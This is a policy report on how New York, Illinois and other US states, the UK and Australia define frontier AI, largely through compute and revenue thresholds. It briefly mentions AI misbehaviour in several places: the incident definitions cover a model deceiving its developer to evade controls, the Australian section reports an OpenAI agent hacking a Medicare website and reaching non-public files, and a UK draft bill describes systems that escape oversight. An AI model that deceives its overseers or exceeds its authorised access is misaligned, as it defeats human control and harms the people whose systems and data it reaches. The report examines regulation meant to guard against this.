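The 2025 act included a rule to stop developers from using distillation to avoid the compute threshold. A distilled model counted as a frontier model if the original was one and the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. An earlier Senate print of the bill had no minimum cost, so even a very small distilled model would have counted. At the year 1 price in the example, $5 million buys 4.8 × 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the general threshold.

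But the clause covered fewer developers than it first appears to, because only a "large developer" had any duties, and a large developer had to have spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. The act would not have applied to a company that had spent only $20 million, distilling a rival's frontier model. A company that had trained a full-size frontier model met the total-spending test automatically, because that model's compute alone cost more than $100 million. The clause therefore applied mainly to the smaller versions that leading developers made of their own models. Any other company would have come under the act only by distilling on a large scale, for instance by making 17 such models at $6 million each.

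The definition had other gaps. It covered only "supervised learning", in which a model learns from examples of the right output, so a developer who used the larger model to score the smaller one's attempts could argue that the clause did not apply. The distilled model had to be smaller than the original and have "similar or equivalent capabilities", but the act had no test for similarity. The clause also excluded a model distilled from a distilled model, because the original had to be a frontier model under the 10^26 and $100 million tests. A developer can collect a rival's outputs through an ordinary customer account, so the state would often have had trouble proving that distillation had happened.

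The amendment still removed some protection. A large developer might train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, keep it for internal use and sell only a distilled version trained with 2 × 10^25. The 2025 act would have required a safety protocol for the distilled version if its training cost more than $5 million, which it would have at either price in the table. Under the amended act, the distilled version is apparently not a frontier model, so it needs no transparency report. The developer must still manage the risks of the larger model, including risks from using it internally. If the developer made the smaller model by cutting down the larger one and training it further, it might also have to count the larger model's compute toward the smaller one's total, since that would be a modification of an existing model. That wording less clearly covers a new model trained only on the original's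 outputs.

### Duties for all frontier developers and for large ones

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has three main duties:

- It must publish a transparency report when or before it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use.
- It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
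- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages them.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only harm that results from a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

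Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, counts only if it causes death or injury. Under the 2025 act, a theft was reportable as soon as it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That rule was better because it gave the authorities a chance to prepare before a stolen model hurt anyone.

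Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must cover how they test for dangerous capabilities, use outside evaluators, protect unreleased model weights and respond to incidents. They must review it at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Their transparency reports must summarize their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

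Large developers also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, current state guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter ends. The public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports under the state's freedom of information law, but the state will publish anonymized incident totals in an annual report starting in 2028.

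That annual report may also recommend changes to the act. The new office that administers the act can make rules and consider further reporting requirements, but it has no express power to change the 10^26 figure. If the threshold becomes outdated, the legislature will probably have to change it.

### Penalties

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue line, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. The 2025 act also let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, but the amended penalty clause omits that power. Neither version lets private individuals sue for violations.

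The amended clause sets these penalties only for large frontier developers, so the RAISE Act has no penalty for smaller ones that breach their duties. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue, for example, must report a fatal loss of control within 72 hours, but the act provides no fine if it fails to. The attorney general might be able to act under another law, since the act preserves existing remedies.

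Registration violations carry their own penalty. The codified text in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. After notice and a hearing, the state can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected, or $365,000 for a full year. Failing to file might also count as failing to transmit a required document, and the attorney general could then seek the larger penalties as well.

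### Registration since November 2026

The state opened its online registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. Two months before the portal opened, WRFA's local radio report *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) had given November as the start of registration. The portal belongs to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the Department of Financial Services. A research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review companies' safety frameworks, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

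Early coverage names only companies that are expected to register. Infobae and The Paypers both mention OpenAI and Anthropic, but the state's announcement named no company, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Epoch AI put an Anthropic model above 10^26 in its 2025 list. No OpenAI model had a published estimate that high, but OpenAI's newer models may well have passed the threshold, especially since New York counts reinforcement learning and other later training.

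On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A state spokesperson declined to explain how officials would act against companies that failed to register, according to The Paypers.

A disclosure statement must give the developer's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. DIGIT may ask for more, but the act itself does not require developers to state how much compute they used in either this statement or their transparency reports. Developers therefore decide for themselves, at least initially, whether they have crossed 10^26. DIGIT must publish a list of the large developers that have filed, so outsiders will be able to compare it with public compute estimates and ask about any missing company.

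## What thresholds have Illinois and other US states chosen?

Illinois, like California and New York, set its thresholds at 10^26 operations for the model and $500 million in annual revenue for the developer. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Connecticut had adopted the same two figures in May, but only for whistleblower protections. Legislators in other states proposed different tests, including one in Michigan based only on dollar amounts, but none of those bills had become law when Pritzker signed SB 315.

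### Who is covered in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the enrolled text that went to the governor, has three definitions that decide who has duties:

- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. As in New York, the developer's later refinement of the model counts towards the total.
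- A frontier developer is anyone who trains such a model or starts to train one.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

All revenue counts, whether or not it comes from AI. A developer's affiliates are companies that control it, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. A laboratory that trains a frontier model and has $50 million in revenue is therefore a large frontier developer if its parent company sells $10 billion worth of groceries. The act doesn't define control, which could matter for a laboratory whose biggest investor holds a large minority stake.

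WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) applies the revenue test to models that "generate" more than $500 million, but the test applies to the company's revenue. The article also gives the property damage threshold for a catastrophic risk as $1 million, while the act sets it at $1 billion.

Illinois's wording is a little less clear than New York's about customers who modify someone else's model. In Illinois, a frontier developer is one that "trains" a frontier model "using computing power" above the threshold. This most naturally means only the computing power the customer itself used, but a regulator could try to add the original developer's total.

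### What the auditors check

Only large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty would begin that April.

The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

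The auditor checks whether a developer complies with a framework that the developer itself wrote, so a company with lax risk thresholds could pass by following them. The audit also wouldn't catch a company that wrongly puts its compute below the threshold, because a developer that believes it used 9 × 10^25 operations has no duty to hire an auditor.

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected during the debate that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News. That fairly describes judging internal controls, but is less true of checking whether a company published a report on time.

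Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first US law to require such audits, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) agrees. However, WTOP News reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough.

The other duties closely follow New York's, and the maximum penalties are the same. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when registration and whistleblower protection begin. The framework and audit duties start a year later. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives 2028 for transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection as well. But the enrolled text applies that date only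 to frameworks and audits, so a developer that waited until 2028 to report an incident would be taking a risk.

### Other laws and bills

| State and text | What triggers the duties | Main duties | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Framework, transparency and incident reports, annual audit | Signed July 2026 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | More than 10^26 operations; an extra duty above $500 million in revenue | Whistleblower protection | In force since October 2026 |
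| Utah HB 286 | At least 10^26 operations and at least $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Public safety and child protection plans | No final vote |
| Michigan HB 4668 | At least $5 million of compute for one model and $100 million in total over 12 months | Safety protocol, report every 90 days, annual audit | In a House committee in March 2026 |
| Massachusetts S 2630 | Same as California | Same as California | Not law by July 2026 |
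| Illinois SB 3312 | Compute, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Framework and incident reports | Back in the Senate's Assignments committee, May 2026 |
| Illinois liability bill | More than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of compute | Safety protocol, in return for protection from liability | Competed with SB 315 |

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) uses the familiar figures but imposes unusually narrow duties. Frontier developers may not punish employees who report dangers, and large ones must set up an anonymous internal reporting channel by January 2027. The maximum fine of $1,000 per violation is too small to deter companies of this size, so the attorney general's power to seek an injunction matters more.

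As the law firm Hunton points out, Connecticut put the compute threshold in its definition of a frontier developer and didn't separately define a frontier model. But the act's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a "frontier model". So if a company has trained a very large model, an employee worried about one of its small models can't be sure that the danger counts as a catastrophic risk under the act.

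The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) is the clearest alternative, with no operations count or revenue test. A company qualifies if it has developed a foundation model using at least $5 million of compute and, in the past 12 months, one or more foundation models using at least $100 million of compute in total. At the New York example's price of $1.50 per chip-hour, a company could qualify with twenty models of about 4.8 × 10^24 operations each, less than half the EU's threshold.

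The bill would therefore cover the smaller models of a developer that spends heavily, including distilled ones, unless the developer's own protocol excluded them as low-risk. It would also cover a start-up that spends heavily but has no revenue yet. But it would stop covering a company that finished no large model for a year, even if the public was still using its old ones. Its dollar thresholds also share a weakness of any cost test, since a fixed amount buys more computing as prices fall. The bill's duties were to begin in January 2026, but LegiList's legislative tracking page, *HB 4668*, still listed it in committee that March.

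Utah's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), added a test based on users. It would have required a large frontier developer to have a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. This test sensibly complements a compute threshold, because harm to children depends much more on who uses a chatbot than on how much compute went into training it. The bill also exempted universities that develop frontier models only for academic research. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan report in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* that bills in Nebraska and Tennessee would also have required child protection plans.

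A bill in the Massachusetts Legislature followed the older design of California's vetoed SB 1047. It covered models that exceeded both the 10^26 threshold and $100 million in compute costs, as well as fine-tuned versions of those models.

The liability bill in the Illinois General Assembly joined the same two figures with "or", so the cost test would have widened the law's coverage rather than narrowing it as in the Massachusetts version. A covered developer would not have been liable for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol. A company just below both thresholds would not have had this protection, which would have given it a reason to want to be above one of them.

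Representative Daniel Didech, who later sponsored SB 315 in the House, first proposed third-party audits in another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. That bill would have covered large chatbot providers as well as frontier developers. SB 315 kept the audits but dropped the child protection plans.

### Why the same two numbers?

The best-documented explanation for the states' choices is that they copied other states' laws. Illinois's definition of a frontier model matches New York's in substance and shares much of its wording, including the list of later training that counts toward the threshold. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe a "Sacramento effect", in which other states follow California, and say that Massachusetts S 2630 reproduces the Californian text. WTOP News describes Illinois's SB 315 as modelled on the California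 and New York laws.

States may have copied the thresholds to make compliance easier. Illinois added audits and Connecticut kept only whistleblower rules, but both kept the shared thresholds. A company can count its training operations once and know whether it passes the compute threshold in all four states, even if its duties differ in each. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the California, New York and Illinois laws a "de facto national compliance standard", and lawmakers estimate that those states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market, according to WTOP News.

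But those describe the result. Legislators may simply have found it easier to borrow a definition that another state had already negotiated. In WTOP News's report, the sponsors argue that regulating AI is urgent and that AI could do harm, but they give no reason for choosing 10^26 over 10^25, or $500 million over some other sum.

The evidence that lobbying shaped the thresholds is weaker. Anthropic supported SB 315 and sent representatives to the signing, and National Law Review reports that other industry stakeholders backed it. Their support suggests some developers found the thresholds acceptable, but it doesn't show that they chose them. TechNet reportedly objected to the audits, which the legislature kept. The revenue test may still have reduced opposition by sparing smaller companies the heavier duties, while the largest developers had to comply with California's law anyway.

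The threat of federal preemption, in which federal law or policy overrides state laws, cannot explain where the numbers came from, because California enacted them in September 2025 and President Trump did not sign his executive order against state AI regulation until that December. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. That might have encouraged states to stay close to a common text, but Utah's experience suggests that doing so offered little protection.

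Utah's bill had a Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, and thresholds almost identical to California's. On 12 February 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" in a memo that gave no further reasons (*Opposition to Utah HB 286*, 2026). White House officials also told Fiefia that no changes would make the bill acceptable, according to Model Republic's newsletter article *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*. The bill included a child protection plan, and the executive order had listed child safety as an exception to preemption (KUER, 2026). The House majority leader still moved to set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote (Utah Public Radio, 2026).

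Federal pressure may well have helped to stop a bill, though the House could have dropped it for other reasons. There is no sign that the pressure changed any threshold. Connecticut and Illinois went ahead after the memo without changing their figures.

Tech Policy Press (2026) looked for a wider deterrent effect. By July 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws that year, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025. The 21 states without one that year had on average about 24 percent more federal broadband funding ($920.9 million against $742.2 million), which is consistent with a fear of losing it. But ten of those states' legislatures were still in session, larger states tend to get more money, and the count includes every sort of AI law. Party control made little difference, as 61 percent of states under full Republican control had enacted a law, compared with 69 percent of those under full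 Democratic control.

Under Illinois's SB 315, a developer can comply by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent, but the state may designate only rules that include comparable incident reporting and independent audits. The act also stops cities and counties from regulating frontier models, so Chicago cannot adopt a lower threshold.

### State laws that regulate uses

Many state AI laws have no compute test because they regulate what a system does. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, for example, applied to "high-risk" systems used in decisions about employment, housing, credit, insurance and education. A program that ranks job applicants can keep someone from getting a job even if its training took a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, so a compute threshold would exclude most of the systems such a law is meant to cover. Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 with a narrower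 law on automated decision-making, according to Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation*.

A state can use both approaches in one law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* notes that Connecticut's act regulates automated hiring tools and sets whistleblower rules for frontier developers.

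## Why do British and Australian plans for frontier AI contain no compute number?

Neither the UK nor Australia has a statute on frontier AI, so neither has had to decide exactly which models one would cover. Both governments have considered compute as a test. The UK suggested it in 2024 but never published a bill. Australia announced binding duties in November 2026 but has not yet defined which companies they would apply to. A private member's bill in the British Parliament would require ministers to monitor compute, but by that it means the hardware a company controls, not the operations used to train a model.

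### The British bill that never came

In February 2024 the Conservative government responded to the consultation on its AI white paper. It was not ready to legislate, but it outlined how thresholds might determine who would be covered by binding rules for the most capable general-purpose systems. It said the thresholds would have to change quickly as the technology did, and could at first combine training compute with benchmarks of capability in particular areas of risk, using both as proxies. The government proposed no figure for either.

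Labour won the election that July. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for legislation, the new government promised to seek requirements for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". The speech did not define "most powerful", and the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. The government delayed the legislation in February 2025, reportedly to align with the Trump administration, and again in June, when ministers wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

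The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, omitted the promise. Its background notes, *King's Speech 2026* (2026), list no bill on frontier AI.

Ministers had already signalled this. In February 2026, Lord Leong told the House of Lords that the government would "legislate where necessary", carefully and without stifling innovation, and that existing regulators already enforced its principles for AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026). In July, another minister answered a question about AI legislation by pointing to a planned "regulation for growth" bill and to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

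These are reasons for not having a frontier AI law, but none of them is an objection to compute thresholds. The institute's work also makes a threshold less necessary for now. Its testing is voluntary, so it can agree with a company on which models to examine without a legal definition of "frontier". A vague boundary does little harm while nobody can be fined for being on the wrong side of it.

### Amendments to the cyber security bill

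Peers and MPs had no AI bill to amend, so they sought to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns the security of essential services. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes three amendments from Lord Tarassenko on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, and one from Lord Birt that would have created a single Office for Cyber Resilience. The government rejected the idea of a single regulator.

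The most widely reported proposal was a "kill switch". TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* reports that Lord Clement-Jones wanted ministers to have the power to shut down AI systems in an emergency. According to Mondaq (2026), the amendments would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems as a last resort, where a problem posed a catastrophic risk to critical infrastructure, national security or human life. The trigger was the danger a system posed at the time, whatever its size, so a training-compute threshold would have made little sense.

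The Cabinet Office rejected the amendments, telling the BBC that the UK could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access at home would not stop people developing or misusing systems elsewhere. That is a fair point about models running on foreign servers, but a weaker argument against being able to switch off a data centre in Britain.

The government then proposed powers of its own in an amendment of 19 October 2026. The amendment would help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Consultation with industry and secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an act) would follow. Smith (2026) is almost certainly describing the same amendment in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, and says it would give the government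 very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

If ministers want a compute test, the secondary legislation would be the natural place for it, since a figure there is easier to revise than one in an act. But a power to investigate incidents can work without a compute test, because investigators can identify the company from the incident.

The bill was not yet law at the start of December. According to UK Parliament, the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December.

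### What the superintelligence bill would measure

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to ban artificial superintelligence. It is the only British text in this group that deals with compute directly. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the non-profit, which campaigns for an international ban, drafted the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The clauses described here come from ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and Parliament's version may differ in places.

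The draft defines a superintelligent system in words, as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because it can overpower, evade or undermine the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Sobel had earlier proposed a Commons amendment with a different verbal definition, covering systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upset international stability, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Nobody can test for either before a system exists, and testing afterwards would be too late if the campaigners are right about the danger. The draft therefore also regulates three kinds of "precursor":

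- Resources, which are essential inputs that someone can measure. Ministers must name compute as one.
- Skills, which are capabilities that suggest a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The draft names cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons.
- Accelerants, which are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names automated AI research and development.

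The draft defines compute as a person's or company's "capacity to perform computational operations" on chips designed or configured mainly for AI. Capacity is how much computing someone could do, so it would naturally be measured in operations per second, or perhaps in chips. A company with 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second has a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. That figure stays the same whether the company spends a month training one large model, trains fifty small ones or only answers customers' questions.

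| | Training threshold, as in New York | Compute in the ControlAI draft |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Operations used to train one model | Capacity of AI chips that a provider controls or supplies |
| Natural unit | FLOP | FLOP/s, or number of chips |
| Who keeps the records | The model's developer | The company that supplies or controls the chips |
| Who sets the level | The legislature, in the act | The Home Secretary, in regulations |
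| Form of the level | 10^26 operations | A customer's share of one provider's capacity |
| What follows | Safety and transparency duties for the developer | The provider reports the customer's share to the government |

The Home Secretary could designate a company as a regulated provider, starting with those that supply a significant share of the country's compute. Each regulated provider would keep a register of its customers, recording how much compute each one receives and, as far as the provider knows, what the compute is for. It would also send the government regular returns showing its total capacity and the proportion going to each customer above a prescribed share.

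That share is the only compute number the draft requires, and it is still blank. The Home Secretary would set it by regulations under the negative procedure, so they would stand unless either House of Parliament voted them down. Oddly, Parliament would have to actively approve removing a provider from the government's list, but not setting the share that determines which customers appear in the returns.

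A percentage can also pick out the wrong customers. If the Home Secretary set it at 5 percent, a customer with 4 percent of a provider's 10^21 FLOP/s would not appear in the provider's return. That customer would have 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s and, at 40 percent of peak speed, could train a model with 10^26 operations in about 72 days. A customer with 10 percent of a much smaller provider with 10^19 FLOP/s would appear, although the same training run would take it nearly eight years. A customer could also split its work between several providers and stay under 5 percent at each.

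The regulations could reduce the problem by setting different shares for large and small providers. The Home Secretary could also ask for the full register, which lists every customer. But the draft doesn't require the register to record how long a customer used the chips, which is needed to calculate total training compute from capacity.

The design has a clear advantage over a training threshold because the government would not depend entirely on developers to report their own totals. The records come from the company that supplies the chips. This advantage disappears when the supplier is also the developer. The definition of a provider includes anyone who "controls" compute, so a developer with its own data centre could be a regulated provider. Its return would show its total capacity, but the draft apparently wouldn't require it to record the training it did for itself.

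The monitoring also covers only compute that someone produces, supplies, distributes, controls or makes available in the UK. The draft's criminal offences are slightly broader and apply if a substantial part of the technical, computational or organisational work takes place in the UK. A London laboratory that designed a model and trained it in an American data centre could therefore commit an offence with a training run that would not appear in any British register.

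No clause forbids training above a given amount of compute. The offences depend on a developer's intent and on the risks it ignores. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops a superintelligent system could go to prison for life, and a company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Intentionally pursuing automated AI research would carry the same penalties, regardless of the compute used.

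The draft bases its presumption on skills. If a developer's work has materially improved one of the listed skills, a court must presume that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. An improvement is "material" if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. A model that gets better at programming tends to get better at cyberattacks too, so an ordinary new release could trigger the presumption. The developer would be convicted only if it had also failed to consider the risk or had proceeded unreasonably, but that still leaves a lot of uncertainty for an offence punishable by life imprisonment. Ministers could set numerical thresholds for judging whether an improvement is material, though these would count only as evidence.

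A ban on superintelligence can include a training threshold. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, a US House bill introduced the same month would pause development of AI systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the responsible secretary would adjust that figure every year. ControlAI's draft would cover dangerous work below that level, but it would be much harder for a developer to know in advance whether it is breaking the law.

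### The bill's prospects

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the government replied that the bill was not the right approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks. The October amendment to the cyber security bill may be one of them.

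Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP introduce a bill with a short speech but does not guarantee it further time. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law because Parliament has little time for them.

The second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, was set for Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) already listed eleven other private members' bills for that day before Sobel introduced his. MPs usually get through only a few on a Friday, and a single objection is enough to stop a bill they haven't debated. Whether they reached Sobel's bill is unconfirmed. Without government support, it had little chance of going further that day.

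### Australia's plan after the Medicare incident

Australia considered a compute number more explicitly than Britain had a few months earlier. In September 2024 its industry department published a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, and asked how the government should decide which general-purpose models were high-risk. The options included a set of principles, the advice of a scientific panel, and a compute threshold, with 10^25 and 10^26 as examples. The government never chose between them. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing law and a new AI Safety Institute, and left out the guardrails.

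The Australian government returned to binding rules in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory AI standards. He aimed to pass them by early 2027, after talks with the states and territories, according to CBA Newsroom's *PM says 'world-first' AI standards to become law within a year* (2026). Much of the early attention went to data centres. In August, Baker McKenzie wrote in *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) that it expected the standards to make data centres pay for new power supplies and limit their water use.

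On 24 September, Albanese revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked a health department website in June. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that the site served Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. The government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and ordered a review across several agencies. It accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, which included considering compulsory reporting, with deadlines, when AI systems misbehave or agents cause cyber incidents.

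It published the recommendations on 10 November, the same day it announced mandatory duties for frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six. Companies that want to operate in Australia would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
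- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents quickly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. But the government published no draft legislation, start date or threshold. It described frontier AI only as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". Piper Alderman lists the definition as one of the main open questions and says it could be based on compute, capability, revenue or something else.

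Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had already recommended much of this plan to the government. Each of the six duties matches a recommendation in the committee's letter to Albanese of 12 October. Its final report followed around the end of November, with 46 recommendations. These call for a "proportionate, risk-based framework", deadlines for reporting incidents, and independent evaluators with the same kind of access as a laboratory's own employees. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions no compute threshold in its account of the report. A short summary for businesses could have left one out, but that would be surprising, because the firm had named the definition as a key open question three weeks earlier.

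The committee also wants licences for large data centres, to enforce national standards on power, water and location. It has not decided who would need one. Even a licence that applied above a certain number of chips would regulate buildings and hardware, and would not affect a company that trained its models abroad. For those companies, the committee suggests evaluation through the international network of AI safety institutes.

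A competing private member's bill from Andrew Gee, an independent MP, would require shutdown mechanisms in "certain advanced AI systems" and stop construction of new AI data centres until Parliament had passed safeguards, according to the Cowra Guardian's *AI boom faces regional reality check*. Gee introduced the bill on 7 September, before the Medicare incident became public, and it had no date for further debate when the newspaper reported on it.

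The Australian government has not said why it left out a number. Most likely, it announced the policy before working out the details. The Medicare incident also gave it no particular reason to settle the definition quickly, because any plausible test of a frontier AI company would include OpenAI. The government objected to how OpenAI had disclosed the incident, and a duty to report quickly would address that.

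### Words or a number?

A verbal definition such as "cutting edge" can last longer than a number. A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, so one meant for a handful of companies could come to cover many more unless someone raised it. What counts as "current technological capability" changes as the technology advances, without anyone amending the definition. Such a definition can also cover a model that performs as well as the leading models with far less training compute.

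The disadvantage is that nobody can calculate whether a model is at the cutting edge. The three invented models in this table show where the tests give different results.

| Model | Above 10^26 operations? | At the cutting edge? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in 2025 with 3 × 10^26 operations, and since overtaken by many rivals | Yes | Probably not |
| Trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, and near the top of most capability tests | No | Yes |
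| Still in training, with 2 × 10^26 operations planned | Yes, if the law counts planned training | Nobody knows yet |

Whether a law should still cover a model that rivals have overtaken depends on the law's purpose. The model is no less risky because rivals improved, and people may still be using it, which favours a fixed compute threshold. But if the aim is to watch for new dangers, the regulator's time is better spent on newer models. Australia's duties would fall on companies, so an old model might stay covered as long as its developer also had a newer one at the frontier.

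The efficient model is the best argument for words, because a threshold of 10^26 misses it entirely, as CCIA objected in South Korea.

The best argument for a compute number is that it can be applied to a model still in training. Australia wants security controls "across all stages of development", which must include the months before anyone can test what the finished model can do. A developer can plan for a compute threshold before it buys the chips, but under a test written in words it would have to guess how its model would compare with rivals that may not exist yet. A company that always expects to lead will assume the law applies. The uncertainty mainly affects the firms just behind, which might take on costly duties unnecessarily or find out too late that they had them.

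A regulator could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing a list of the companies it considers covered. ControlAI's draft does this for compute providers, requiring the Home Secretary to give each one notice and reasons, publish the list and review it at least once a year. With a similar list for a law aimed at perhaps ten developers, companies could see whether they were covered without calculating anything. But the list would also give officials a lot of discretion, and a new developer could escape the duties until someone noticed it.

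Britain's 2024 idea of combining compute with capability benchmarks still looks like the best starting point. Australia could keep its verbal definition in the act, set a compute figure in the regulations above which a model is presumed to meet that definition, and let the regulator add capable models that fall below the figure. If the figure were 10^26, the largest American developers would already be tracking their training compute against it under the New York, California and Illinois rules, so the extra cost to them would be small. The regulator would need good evidence from testing to add a model below the figure, and the independent evaluations in Australia's plan could provide it.

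## Did Brazil, Canada and other countries copy the EU's compute presumption?

Brazil copied the EU's "systemic risk" category but apparently not its compute threshold. The AI bill that the Brazilian Senate passed in December 2024 defines systemic risk by a system's effects on people's rights, and neither the definition nor the duties that depend on it mention training compute. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in January 2025, had neither the category nor a threshold. Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Taiwan and Chile have laws or bills that regulate AI by level of risk, but none is known to use a compute figure.

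Another country could copy any of three parts of the EU AI Act without the others. The first is its risk tiers, under which the Act bans some uses of AI, regulates others heavily and leaves most alone. The second is its systemic risk category, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models. The third is its presumption that a model belongs in that category if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

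### How Brazil's bill defines systemic risk

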